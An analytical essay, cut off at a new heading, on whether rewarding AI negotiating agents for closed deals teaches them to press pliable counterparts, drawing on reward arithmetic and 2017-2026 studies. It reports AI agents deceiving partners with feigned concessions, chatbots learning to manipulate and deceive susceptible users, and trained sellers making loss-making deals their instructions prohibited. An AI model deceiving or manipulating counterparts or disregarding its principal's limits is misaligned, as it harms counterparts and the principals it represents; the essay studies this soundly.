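# Whether deal-completion rewards teach AI negotiators to extract concessions from pliable counterparts

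## Bargaining, rewards and what counts as a pliable counterpart

In automated negotiation, a software agent bargains on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. It might bargain over the price of a used car, the terms of a supply contract or the date of a meeting. Language models have made this practical in ordinary conversation, and such agents are starting to appear in sales and procurement. Developers can improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises, receives a score at the end of each attempt, and shifts towards whatever behaviour preceded high scores. The easiest score to compute is whether a deal closed. But if some practice counterparts give way under pressure and others don't, an agent rewarded for closing deals might learn to put pressure on the ones who give way.

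### A price negotiation

Say Ana is selling a used bicycle and Ben is interested. A dealer has already offered Ana $100, so she will accept nothing less from Ben. Ben can buy a similar bicycle elsewhere for $160 and will pay no more than that. These limits are the two reservation prices. Behind each of them stands a walkaway option, i.e. what the party gets if it leaves without a deal: the dealer's $100 for Ana, the other bicycle for Ben. (Negotiation textbooks call this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".)

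Any price between $100 and $160 leaves both better off than walking away. That range is the zone of possible agreement, and its $60 width is the gain they are dividing. At $115, Ana gains $15 and Ben gains $45, so their surplus shares are 25% and 75%. If Ben's limit were $90, there would be no zone, and the sensible outcome would be no deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) use these same definitions in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* and build about a third of their simulated cases without a zone, to test whether a model will walk away when it should.

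Neither party can see the other's limit, so both have to use offers to estimate it. If Ana asks for $150, Ben offers $105, and Ana comes down to $140, her $10 reduction is a concession. Bergemann and colleagues express concessions as a fraction of the room a party has left. Ana had $50 between her asking price and her limit, so she conceded 20%. They also report the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. A party that accepts every offer has a perfect deal rate but a very low surplus share.

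### Learning from the end of the conversation

For example, in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of the Gemma 4 language model, each as a seller. The seller and a buyer bargain over a contract with seven to ten terms. The seller opens, and they alternate for at most twelve rounds. Each turn consists of two or three sentences of prose plus a structured counter-offer or acceptance, so that a program can identify the current offer without interpreting the prose. The buyer is another language model (GPT-5.4-mini in 80% of episodes, GPT-5.5 in the rest) with frozen weights, so it learns nothing from one episode to the next. A formula scores the result of each conversation as a single number, and the training algorithm adjusts the seller after every 128 conversations.

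In one of its oldest forms, an algorithm by the name of REINFORCE, the adjustment is

change in the model ∝ (*R* − *μ*) × ∇ log *π*(the agent's own words)

Here *R* is the reward for this conversation, *μ* is the average reward so far, and the last factor is the direction to change the model's parameters to make those words more likely. An above-average reward therefore makes everything the agent said in the conversation somewhat more likely next time, and a below-average reward makes it less likely. Much of the 2026 work uses a newer algorithm, GRPO, which compares each run's reward with those of other runs on the same task and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards.

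The rule does not identify which sentence earned the reward. If the seller complimented the buyer's taste, then refused to move on price and got a deal, the algorithm reinforces the compliment along with the refusal. The reinforcement of useless sentences cancels out only over many conversations, because they appear just as often in failed ones. Tabacof and Joglekar could have scored individual turns, but that would have required a theory of good bargaining, and they wanted the model to find its own. As a result, the reward does not distinguish between tactics, so an honest argument and a bluff earn the same if they lead to the same contract in the same number of rounds.

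### Three rewards

Write *D* for whether a deal closed (1 if it did, 0 if not) and *F* for the agent's surplus share. With a seller's limit *s*, a buyer's limit *b* and a price *p*, *F* is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) for a seller and (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) for a buyer. Then

- closing reward: *R* = *D*
- surplus reward: *R* = *D* × *F*
- mixed reward: *R* = *D* × (*c* + *F*)

where *c* is a bonus for closing. At *c* = 0 the mixed reward is simply the surplus reward. As *c* grows, the share matters less and less by comparison, and the agent's incentives approach those of the closing reward. For an agent selling Ana's bicycle to Ben the numbers look like this:

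| Outcome | Closing reward | Surplus reward | Mixed reward, *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $105 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Deal at $130 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Deal at $155 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.22 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The closing reward gives the agent no reason to prefer $155 to $105, and every reason to avoid the bottom row.

The bonus also changes how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the agent can have a certain deal at a 40% share, or hold out for a 90% share with an even chance of losing the buyer. Under the surplus reward, holding out is worth 0.45 on average, compared with 0.40 for the certain deal. With a bonus of 0.3, the certain deal is worth 0.70 and holding out only 0.60. Under the closing reward, the certain deal is worth 1 and holding out 0.5.

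Published experiments use variants of these rewards, and none of the three teams described here trained on closing alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, train a buyer on the surplus reward almost exactly as above, with a penalty of −1 if the buyer offers more than its budget. Bergemann and colleagues also use the surplus share, but add points for well-formed commands and for consistency between one offer and the next. Tabacof and Joglekar effectively use a mixed reward. Their seller gets its own utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, if a deal closes, and −0.3 if none does. Adding 0.3 to every outcome doesn't change how the outcomes compare, and it gives 0 for no deal and utility plus 0.3 for a deal, as in the last column of the table. The match is imperfect because their scale runs from the seller's worst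 feasible contract to its best, not between two reservation prices, and because they subtract small penalties for malformed turns and long conversations. They note that the seller does better to accept its worst feasible contract than to leave without a deal.

### Pliability

A pliable counterpart concedes much in response to a given amount of pressure; a firm one concedes little. The important words are "in response to". Pliability is a slope:

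pliability = extra concession ÷ the extra pressure that produced it

Pressure here means whatever a bargainer does to make the other side concede without offering anything in exchange, such as an extreme opening, a refusal to budge or a threat to leave. Researchers can score at least some of this. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measure how much of the bargaining range an agent's first offer claims, how much it concedes in each later offer, and how often it presents one of its user's mild preferences as a fixed limit. Threats and stubborn silences have no natural common unit, so in practice researchers have to compare counterparts under the same treatment.

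A counterpart is pliable if pressure changes their offer, which is easily confused with having money to spend. Clara is rich and would pay up to $400 for Ana's bicycle, but she offers $120 and does not move, however long Ana holds out, until Ana accepts. Dev is poor and cannot go above $115. He opens at $102 and adds $4 each time Ana sighs and mentions another buyer, so after three rounds he pays $114. Dev is the more pliable buyer because that pressure raised his offer by $12 and would not have raised Clara's.

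The surplus reward favors the less profitable of the same two sales. Ana earns $20 over her limit from Clara and only $14 from Dev. Clara's zone of possible agreement is $300 wide and Dev's is $15, so Ana's share of the surplus is 0.07 with Clara and 0.93 with Dev. An agent rewarded for its share would therefore get about 14 times as much for the sale to Dev, even though the sale to Clara made Ana more money. Under the closing reward, both sales score 1.

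Impatience is also distinct from pliability. A buyer with a train to catch may raise the offer every five minutes because time is short, even if the seller applies no pressure. An ill-informed buyer who believes that such bicycles cost $200 may gladly pay $155, but become less willing after seeing a price guide. These traits overlap in real people, and a deadline may well make someone easier to push. An experiment could separate them by holding the limit, the deadline and the information fixed and varying only the pressure.

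A simulator makes that possible. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated counterparts from separate parts: a reservation price, an outside option (fixed at zero), a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. With each new offer, a counterpart closes some fraction of the gap between its last offer and its limit. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise the fraction, and an aggressive stance lowers it. Another term depends on how much the agent has recently conceded, and its weight varies with the counterpart's stance. Where that weight is positive, an agent that stops conceding gets larger concessions in return. This term comes closest to pliability as defined here, because the others make a counterpart soft or hard whatever the agent does.

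Targeting means applying more pressure to a counterpart *because* it shows signs of being pliable. An agent that presses everyone equally hard is not targeting, even though it will still take the most from pliable counterparts. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from final prices alone. They also need to know how hard the agent pushed each counterpart and what it had seen before it pushed.

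### Where training starts from

Training a negotiator on the value of the final deal goes back to *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), from Facebook AI Research. The paper collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls that they valued differently, and trained a network to imitate them. The imitator wrote fluent English but bargained poorly. The paper calls it "overly willing to compromise", and in the deals it reached with humans it averaged 6.2 points out of 10 to their 7.6. The network was then trained further with reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the imitator. The reward was the value of the items the agent received, or zero without agreement, which makes it a surplus reward measured in points instead of shares. When the agent also simulated possible continuations before each message, it beat the imitator by 8.3 points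 to 4.2 and closed 94% of negotiations.

Some of the agent's behavior was deceptive. In one dialogue, where only the two hats were worth anything to it, the agent used a trick that nobody had programmed. It first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up four worthless books as if this were a sacrifice, and got the maximum score.

The same agent closed only 57% of its negotiations with humans, compared with 77% for the imitator, because people often preferred to take nothing rather than give in to a partner who rephrased the same demand every turn. That tactic had worked better on the frozen imitator. This is an early case of an agent learning how hard to push from a practice partner that yielded too easily. But the agent practised against only one partner, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have learned to tell soft partners from firm ones.

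Language models of 2025 and 2026 tend to concede readily, at least as buyers. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, before giving it any negotiation training. It tended to open close to its budget, and in the deals it closed it captured 24% of the available surplus. GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, closed 92% of its deals and captured 44%. In one case the Qwen buyer had a budget of $56 for a product with a list price of $70. It opened at $50, heard a counter-offer of $60, and jumped straight to $56, which left its principal with no gain. Before training, a model like this can already reach deals by paying more of its principal's money.

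Researchers are mostly guessing at why models behave this way. Bergemann and colleagues blame pre-training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, play the same chip-trading game in separate groups. The models made generous offers that other models usually accepted. The researchers suggest training on cooperative dialogue, a passive aversion to risk and a dislike of lopsided outcomes as possible causes, but acknowledge that the explanation remains unclear.

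The tendency to concede is weaker than these results suggest. Part of it comes from the role a model plays. In a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five models, the models' average surplus shares ranged from 24% to 47% as buyer and from 50% to 77% as seller, a role with the advantage of naming the first price. Zhang and colleagues tested thirteen models in both roles against their simulator. All but one (GPT-4o-mini) closed at least 95% of the feasible deals and captured between 52% and 69% of the surplus. These results don't suggest capitulation, although a simulator with fixed rules may be an easier opponent than a good language model. Every model still did one to six percentage points worse when the counterpart's wording revealed its stance, and Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to models conceding too much in response to warm language.

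Context also changes how models bargain by default. Pan and colleagues ran eight recent models through seven bargaining games, with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult during play. With a user, the agents opened more aggressively on average and earned 13.7% more. The extra earnings disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

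## The argument premise by premise

Language models tend to concede when nobody has trained them to bargain, so an agent that leans on pliable counterparts would have to pick up the habit in training. The argument that a closing reward would teach it has six premises:

1. The agent receives a reward only if a deal closes.
2. Its training counterparts differ in firmness.
3. Closing a deal takes a concession from someone, and the agent's own concessions are limited or costly.
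4. The agent can tell which counterparts yield.
5. Pressure on a pliable counterpart raises the chance of closing more than the same pressure on a firm one.
6. Training finds this pattern and reinforces it.

If all six premises hold, the agent should come to rely on pliable counterparts for the concessions that close its deals. No known experiment tests the whole argument. The evidence on individual premises comes from arithmetic, from agents trained on other rewards or not trained to bargain at all, and in some cases from studies of people.

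### The reward and the practice partners

The closing, surplus and mixed rewards all satisfy premise 1, so that premise can't explain why a closing reward in particular would teach an agent to press pliable counterparts.

This premise is false if the developer also rewards something other than the deal. Bergemann and colleagues add points for readable messages, working commands and consistent offers. These make up 1.5 of a possible 2.5 points, and the agent can earn them without a deal. An agent that earns all of them but reaches no deal therefore scores 1.5. An agent that closes a deal with 30% of the surplus scores only 1.35 if a fifth of its messages are unreadable, a fifth of its remaining commands fail, and it makes one inconsistent offer. This probably matters only early in training, because once the agent earns the 1.5 points in every conversation, only the deal changes its score.

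Premise 1 also fails if walking away sometimes earns the highest reward. Liu and colleagues include cases where the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget. Any deal in those cases scores below zero, so the buyer does best to leave without one.

Premise 2 is false of most published training runs. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer on 802 products whose costs varied, but the same model played the seller every time. Bergemann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the only opponent during reinforcement learning. Like Lewis and colleagues' agent, these agents trained against a single partner, so they got little practice in deciding whom to push.

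Developers could easily supply more variety. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) tests a broker against five types of simulated carrier. The cooperative carrier opens at 30% of the range above its cost, concedes up to 8% per round and never walks away. The hardliner opens at 90%, concedes at most 1% per round early on, and leaves in round 8. But language models may not play tough carriers firmly. The two toughest types reached agreement 63% of the time when a language model played them, compared with only 4.4% when a formula did. Most of the types are also soft or hard regardless of what the broker does, and only the tit-for-tat carrier has a concession rule that mirrors the broker's moves. Premise 2 requires counterparts that differ in how they respond to pressure, which a range of personalities may or may not provide.

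### Two buyers and one seller

Premise 3 contains two claims. The first, that closing a deal requires a concession from at least one side, is true whenever the two sides' opening positions don't already overlap, as in most negotiations. The second, that the agent's own concessions are limited or penalized, is much more doubtful. Under a pure closing reward, an agent loses no reward by giving away its principal's money, and some experiments on closing bias suggest that agents do this.

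Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 meets two buyers. Under pressure, the pliable buyer will pay up to 90 and the firm buyer up to 60. (They may be equally rich and want the item equally. The ceilings describe how far pressure can move them.)

With a pure closing reward, the agent can charge both buyers the same price, such as 55 or anything else from 50 to 60, close both deals and get the maximum score of 2. It doesn't need to know which buyer is which. It could also charge them different prices, but it would score 2 whether the pliable buyer paid 51 or 90. In practice the agent would probably favour low prices, because it can't see the buyers' ceilings and buyers are less likely to refuse a lower price.

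Now suppose the principal insists that closed deals average at least 70. The firm buyer will pay 60 at most, so the pliable buyer must pay at least 80 for both deals to go through. If the agent sells to the firm buyer for 55, the pliable buyer must pay 85, in effect subsidizing the firm one.

A discount budget has the same effect as an average target and may sound less artificial. Say the list price is 90 and the agent can give discounts totalling 40 across the two sales. The firm buyer won't buy without a discount of 30, which leaves 10 for the pliable buyer, who again pays 80.

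A third possibility is to set a minimum price for every deal. If the minimum is 70, the firm buyer gets no deal and the agent can score only 1.

| Limit on the agent's concessions | Firm buyer pays | Pliable buyer pays | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 50 to 60 | 50 to 90 | 2 |
| Average of at least 60 | up to 60 | at least 60 | 2 |
| Average of at least 70 | up to 60 | at least 80 | 2 |
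| Average of at least 75 | 60 | 90 | 2 |
| Every deal at least 70 | no deal | 70 to 90 | 1 |

For an average target *A* between 60 and 75, the pliable buyer must pay at least 2*A* − 60. Raising the target by one unit raises the pliable buyer's minimum price by two, because the firm buyer won't pay any more. Below 60, both buyers can pay the same price, and neither subsidizes the other.

The floor on every deal treats the pliable buyer better than the target for the average price does. Under the floor, the pliable buyer can pay 70 instead of 80, because that price doesn't have to support a second sale, but the firm buyer loses out. Binding limits therefore differ in how much they make the agent extract from the pliable side.

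A pure closing reward can teach some pressure without these extra limits in one case, when a buyer opens below the seller's cost. If the cost is 50 and the buyer opens at 40, the agent has to move the buyer up by 10 or lose the deal, but it has no reason to continue past 50. If a firm buyer and a pliable buyer both open at 40, the firm one takes more pushing to reach 50, so an agent rewarded only for closing might push the firm buyer harder instead of targeting the pliable one.

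The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3. The closing reward alone does not determine the terms of a deal, but a limit on the agent's own concessions can make the pliable buyer's money necessary to close one. Most sellers' agents will have some such limit, if only because their principals would otherwise stop using them, but it affects what the agent learns only if the developer builds it into training. Mediators are an exception because they have nothing of their own to concede.

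### Recognition, pressure and learning

Premise 4 fails if pliable counterparts look like everyone else, and some have a reason to hide their pliability. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers with high demand posed as low-demand buyers in 13.8% of their turns on average. Buyers who really had low demand used the same kind of language in 1.3% of theirs. A language model classified the turns. The high-demand buyers were hiding their willingness to pay, which is not quite the same as hiding pliability, but the same motive applies. However, they did not pose more often when they were impatient and therefore easier to exploit.

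An agent may not need to identify pliable counterparts in advance. It could press every counterpart for one round, press again if the offer moves, and settle if it doesn't. This rule would direct most of the pressure at pliable counterparts, using only the last two offers. So premise 4 may be easier to satisfy than it looks, although the agent still has to pay attention to those offers, which current models are not very good at. Zhang and colleagues asked models to state their beliefs about the counterpart in each round and found that no frontier model's beliefs became more accurate over ten rounds. Their guesses about the counterpart's stance were the least accurate.

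An agent may also understand its counterpart without being able to take advantage of it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what their negotiating partner valued. The agents modelled the partner's preferences accurately and early, yet the informed side did not reliably get better outcomes, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 matched a computed reference strategy when told the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance. That result doesn't separate the effect of knowing the counterpart is pliable from the effect of knowing its reservation price, and a model that knows exactly how much a buyer can pay hardly needs to know anything else. The two studies are compatible if models can use a stated reservation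 price but do little with softer information.

Premise 5 is about the extra chance of a deal that pressure buys. Suppose the two buyers from the example both currently offer 58. One more round of pressure would add 15 to the pliable buyer's offer and 2 to the firm buyer's. Whether the agent should press then depends on the lowest price it can accept:

- At 50, it can accept both offers immediately, so pressure is pointless.
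- At 60, one round of pressure closes both deals.
- At 70, one round closes the deal with the pliable buyer, who now offers 73, and no amount closes the other.
- At 80, one round closes neither, and a second round closes only the pliable buyer's.

Premise 5 is therefore true only if the remaining gap is too wide for the firm buyer to close but narrow enough for the pliable buyer to close. The limit from premise 3 sets that gap, so the two premises are less independent than they appear in the numbered list. If the agent can always lower its own price to 50, both premises fail.

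Pressure can also drive people away. Liu (2026, *Faithful Delegates?*) tested simple rule-based agents against a scripted counterparty that leaves after repeated unrealistic proposals. When the agent never conceded, the counterparty walked out in 97% of scenarios. If pliable counterparts have better alternatives than firm ones, or dislike being pushed, they may leave first, and premise 5 would be false.

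The closest evidence for premise 5 comes from Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. In 200 cases per pairing, no price suited both sides and the right outcome was no deal. With OpenAI's o3 model as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%. When o3 also played the seller, this never happened. So some deals closed only because the weaker seller gave way. But a proper test of premise 5 would require o3 to press every seller equally, and it may not have done so, since it chose its own offers each time.

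The remaining premise concerns the learning itself. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the agent sometimes tries and that earns more than the alternatives. A reward for closing alone makes the second condition hard to meet. Suppose an agent starts out closing 95% of feasible deals, as nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' models did. Its average reward is then 0.95, so in the basic algorithm a closed deal counts only 0.05 above average and a failed one counts 0.95 below. The agent therefore learns mainly from its few failures. If those failures came from pressing firm counterparts, it should learn to press firm counterparts less, which would leave pliable ones under relatively more pressure. If it cannot tell the two apart, it should learn to press everyone less. Once every deal closes, learning stops because every reward equals the average.

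The first condition looks easier to meet. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, with no bargaining involved. They started from a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all cases, and relied on random variation in its replies to produce behavior that scored better. Within a few rounds of training, the model still learned to manipulate and deceive users. When only some users rewarded this behavior, it learned to confine it to them. This makes premise 6 plausible in general, but the analogy is weak in two ways. Manipulation raised those chatbots' scores, whereas a reward for closing alone scores a harsh deal no higher than a generous one. Their conversations were also only one or two steps long. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, closer to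 the length of a negotiation, training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behavior.

### Three conclusions and how to test them

People who find the argument convincing may conclude that pliable counterparts end up with worse terms, that the agent presses them harder, or that it seeks them out. Each of these claims can be true without the other two, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

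Worse terms for pliable counterparts are the easiest effect to find, but they are the weakest evidence that a model has learned to extract concessions, since they can arise without any targeting. Two studies found such gaps in models that had not been rewarded for closing deals. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) assigned personalities to language models in a buying and selling game. Altruistic buyers won only about 44% of their games, while competitive and cunning ones won more than 62%. Prices also dropped significantly when an aggressive buyer met an altruistic or cooperative seller. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 as a seller took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini-2.5-Flash but 67.7% from another copy of itself.

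A test of this conclusion would keep the counterparts' reservation prices fixed, vary only how much they concede under pressure, and compare the final prices before and after training on a closing reward. The price gap between pliable and firm counterparts would have to widen after training to count as an effect of the reward. In the two-buyer example, the gap might well narrow, because an agent that drifts towards charging everyone 55 treats the pliable buyer better than an untrained agent that haggles.

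To test whether the agent presses pliable counterparts harder, the experimenter has to script the counterparts so that pliability itself doesn't affect the conversation. Two buyers have the same limit and answer any given offer with the same counter-offer, but their messages differ. One writes that haggling makes them nervous and they would like to get it over with. The other writes that they do this for a living. If the agent opens higher with the nervous buyer, concedes more slowly or threatens to leave more often, it is responding to the sign of pliability, because nothing else differs.

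Decades ago, economists tested whether human sellers treat buyers differently when the buyers bargain the same way. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to bargain for 306 cars at Chicago dealerships. The testers worked in pairs that each included a white man, and all followed the same script: they waited for an offer, countered with the dealer's estimated cost, and then raised their offers by a fixed rule. White men received first offers averaging $1,019 above the dealer's cost, and dealers gave up 45% of that profit during the negotiation. Black men received first offers averaging $1,954 above cost, and dealers gave up only 15%. Dealers also demanded deposits more often from testers who weren't white men (38%, compared with 26%), a kind of pressure that price data alone wouldn't show.

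Ayres and Siegelman suggest that dealers were partly guessing how much each customer would pay, which salespeople call "qualifying the buyer". A test of an AI negotiator would face the same ambiguity. An agent that presses a nervous buyer might have inferred that the buyer is easy to push, has no other offers, or has more money. One remedy is to tell the agent the limits and walkaway options of both the nervous buyer and the comparison buyer. If it still presses the nervous buyer harder, inferences about money or other offers can't explain the difference.

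Simulators for such a test largely exist. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the counterpart's tone never changes the price it has already settled on. Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* benchmark runs each of 252 situations in seven versions. Four of these have the same concession schedule as a cooperative control and differ only in language. Those versions test how well an agent resists pressure and trickery. An experimenter could replace the counterpart's tricks with signs of pliability and instead measure how much pressure the agent applies.

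Scripts that differ only in wording would not detect an agent that responds only to offers. A second version of the test could start the buyers at different offers and then make the offers equal. One buyer raises its offer from 50 to 60 in the first two rounds, the other from 59 to 60, and both follow the same script from then on. An agent that holds out longer against the first buyer is responding to the history of concessions.

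*Not competent enough to know the difference?* (Kray, Kennedy and Van Zant, 2014) also provides evidence from people on this conclusion. In one study, 328 participants read descriptions of negotiators and expected the other side to adopt lower ethical standards towards a negotiator who seemed incompetent and therefore easy to mislead. In another, which used records of face-to-face exercises among MBA students, negotiators deceived women more than men, and women entered more deals under false pretenses as a result. The first study controlled the signs of incompetence but measured only expectations. The second measured behavior, but the students followed no script, so differences in how the women and men negotiated could have contributed to the result.

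So far, untrained models show little sign of strong targeting. Zhang and colleagues found that bargaining styles differed much more between models than they did within one model across different kinds of counterpart. This is a useful baseline because a closing reward that taught targeting should make a model's style vary more from one kind of counterpart to another.

An agent can seek out pliable counterparts only if it has some choice over whom it deals with. Training that assigns one counterpart per episode removes that choice, so it cannot reveal this behavior or teach it directly. A suitable test would give the agent ten open conversations and, say, thirty turns to divide among them. The experimenter would randomly choose which counterparts show signs of pliability, then record how many turns the agent spends on each conversation and which conversations it drops.

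A closing reward could produce this behavior even if it had no effect on terms. Suppose a pliable buyer agrees to a price of 55 after two rounds and a firm buyer agrees to the same price after four. In twelve rounds, an agent can close six deals with pliable buyers or three with firm ones. If it earns 1 per deal, it should look for pliable buyers, even though both kinds pay the same price. This incentive comes from the agent's limited time and doesn't depend on premise 3.

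Ayres and Siegelman checked for a related kind of sorting, in which dealers steer some customers towards cars with more expensive options. They found that the average cost of the cars did not differ significantly between groups of testers. Salespeople spent an average of 40.8 minutes with testers who weren't white men, compared with 36.2 minutes with white men. An AI agent that spent more turns on some customers might be seeking them out or just pressing them for longer, and the experimenter would have to read the conversations to find out which.

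## When the agent's own side supplies the concession

An agent rewarded only for closing deals can often close one by lowering its own price, at its principal's expense. Training should then make it concede readily to every counterpart, whether or not that counterpart would yield under pressure.

### Why giving in is the cheapest way to close

Suppose an agent has to sell Ana's bicycle to a stranger. The stranger's limit is equally likely to be any amount from $100 to $200, and the agent names one price, which the stranger accepts or rejects. Ana's limit is still $100.

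| Asking price | Chance of a sale | Ana's gain from a sale | Ana's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | 20% | $80 | $16 |
| $150 | 50% | $50 | $25 |
| $120 | 80% | $20 | $16 |
| $100 | 100% | $0 | $0 |

Ana does best at $150, but the closing reward averages out to the chance of a sale, so it is highest at $100, where she gains nothing. Training should find that price easily because each dollar off, down to $100, adds one percentage point to the chance of a sale. Conversations in which the agent happens to ask for a little less therefore earn slightly more reward on average. If some strangers have limits below $100, going below Ana's limit keeps raising the chance of a sale at the same rate, and the agent learns to sell at a loss unless the developer adds a rule or a penalty.

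Haggling over several rounds doesn't change this. Say a buyer has offered $110 and the agent can either accept, which closes the deal for certain, or press for more. If pressing loses 2% of pliable buyers and 20% of firm ones, accepting scores better with both, and the extra money a pliable buyer would have paid adds nothing to the score.

The difference in risk does affect how quickly the agent stops pressing. The gain from giving in is ten times as large with the firm buyer as with the pliable one, so pressure on firm buyers should fade first. Anyone who tested the agent partway through training might then see it pressing pliable buyers harder and conclude that the reward had taught it to. Before drawing that conclusion, they would have to check that pressure on pliable buyers had risen since the start of training, and not just fallen more slowly.

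The agent's instructions could counteract this. Most principals tell their agent to get a good price, and a reward that ignores price gives the agent no reason to disobey if obeying loses no deals. But in the table, holding out for $150 loses half the sales.

### Training Qwen to trade

Bergemann and colleagues ran the training experiment that bears most directly on this objection. They trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3, each in two stages.

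The first stage was imitation. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, negotiated against a copy of itself in their simulator. The researchers filtered the transcripts, cut each one into a separate example for every turn, and trained Qwen to produce the move that DeepSeek-R1 had made next. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. Qwen played the buyer or the seller at random against GPT-4.1, which did not learn, and made eight attempts at each case. The reward was

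*R* = 0.5 × (readable messages) + 0.5 × (working commands) + 0.5 × (consistency) + (surplus share)

The first two components are the fraction of messages that contain a valid command and the fraction of those commands that run. An agent loses half of the consistency component if it accepts an offer worse than one it turned down earlier, and the other half if it proposes terms worse than ones the opponent has already refused. The last component is the surplus reward, so a seller earned more if it held out for a higher price and got it, and the total reward did not depend only on closing a deal.

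The researchers tested each size of Qwen untrained, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. Each version played both roles against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, a tougher bargainer that Qwen had not faced in training. Each of the 24 combinations covered 800 cases, half of them without a zone of possible agreement, for a total of 19,200 negotiations.

The 14B seller shows the largest swing. Against GPT-4.1, it closed 97.3% of the feasible deals before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. Its share of the surplus in the deals it closed rose from 39.4% to 58.0%, then fell to 40.2%. For both model sizes, in both roles and against both opponents, imitation raised this share by 15 to 40 percentage points, and reinforcement learning brought it back to within five points of its starting value, usually within two.

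Principals with little room to bargain did worst. In the fifth of cases where the buyer's limit was lowest, the 14B buyer captured 30.7% of the surplus from o3-mini after imitation but only 2.9% after reinforcement learning, which means it then paid nearly as much as its principal was willing to pay.

The 8B seller also made more deals at a loss. In the 400 cases without a zone, it sold to o3-mini below its own limit 16 times (4.0%) before training, once (0.25%) after imitation and 26 times (6.5%) after reinforcement learning. The rise from 1 to 26 is far too big to be chance, although the difference between 16 and 26 could be. The agent did this even though its instructions prohibited loss-making deals and told it to calculate its gain before deciding. The 14B seller never sold at a loss in more than 0.25% of these cases, but with only two sizes it is hard to know whether the extra capacity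 protected it.

### How much the reward explains

Bergemann and colleagues think reinforcement learning pushed the models towards closing deals because closing can earn points for surplus, whereas walking away always earns zero. They also note that a loss-making sale scores the same zero on surplus as a sensible refusal, and that the consistency component doesn't penalize such a sale. They think Qwen learned to hold out for good terms through imitation.

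This is an interpretation of the results, since they did not train a second set of models on a different reward for comparison. It can be checked against their own figures, though. Multiplying the deal rate by the surplus share in closed deals gives roughly the average score on the surplus component in feasible cases, with failed negotiations counting as zero. Against GPT-4.1 the products are:

| Model and role | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
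|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller | 38% | 29% | 40% |
| 14B buyer | 23% | 32% | 21% |
| 8B seller | 26% | 43% | 25% |
| 8B buyer | 16% | 35% | 14% |

The explanation fits the 14B seller, which held out too often after imitation and raised its score from 29% to 40% by giving way. In the other three rows, reinforcement learning lowered the score on the component that was supposed to be driving it. The 8B buyer closed fewer deals (69.8%, down from 86.3%), so a bias towards closing can't explain its decline. The pattern against o3-mini is the same.

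Other parts of the set-up may have favored quick settlements. An agent that accepts the first offer can't later accept a worse one, so it runs less risk of losing consistency points. The simulator also ended any negotiation that exceeded the 13,312 tokens allowed in training, as one lasting all ten rounds could, and gave it a total reward of zero. The researchers arranged for the failed run itself to have almost no effect on the model, but GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same case, so a zero would still have made the shorter negotiations score better by comparison.

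It's also possible that the models never firmly learned DeepSeek-R1's bargaining style, and that almost any further training would have erased it. That would help explain why the final models so closely resemble the untrained ones, even though the training objective penalized straying from the imitation-trained version. Liu and colleagues' buyer, trained on a similar surplus reward, became a harder bargainer, so a reward of zero for no deal can't be enough on its own to make an agent soft.

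The 14B seller ended up closing almost every deal, more than it had at the imitation stage, but it took a smaller share of each. Its principal still came out ahead because the extra deals outweighed the smaller shares. The arithmetic of Ana's bicycle suggests that an agent rewarded only for closing would keep lowering its price even when the extra deals no longer made up for the lower price, but the experiment did not test such a reward.

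The Qwen models showed no sign of learning to push their counterparts into mistakes. After Qwen's reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini accepted loss-making deals in at most 0.25% of the cases with no zone of possible agreement, and in at most 0.75% of the others. In the same paper's tournament, o3 had got GPT-4.1, Qwen's practice partner, to sell at a loss, but the trained Qwen buyers never did so in 800 attempts.

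Bergemann and colleagues find this unsurprising because the reward "provides no signal for pressuring opponents." That is true of loss-making deals in cases without a zone of possible agreement, where there is no surplus to share, but not of ordinary concessions, because every dollar the counterpart gives up inside the zone raises the agent's share of the surplus. The reward therefore favored pressing for those dollars, yet the models ended up with fewer of them than after imitation.

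### Estate agents and software salespeople

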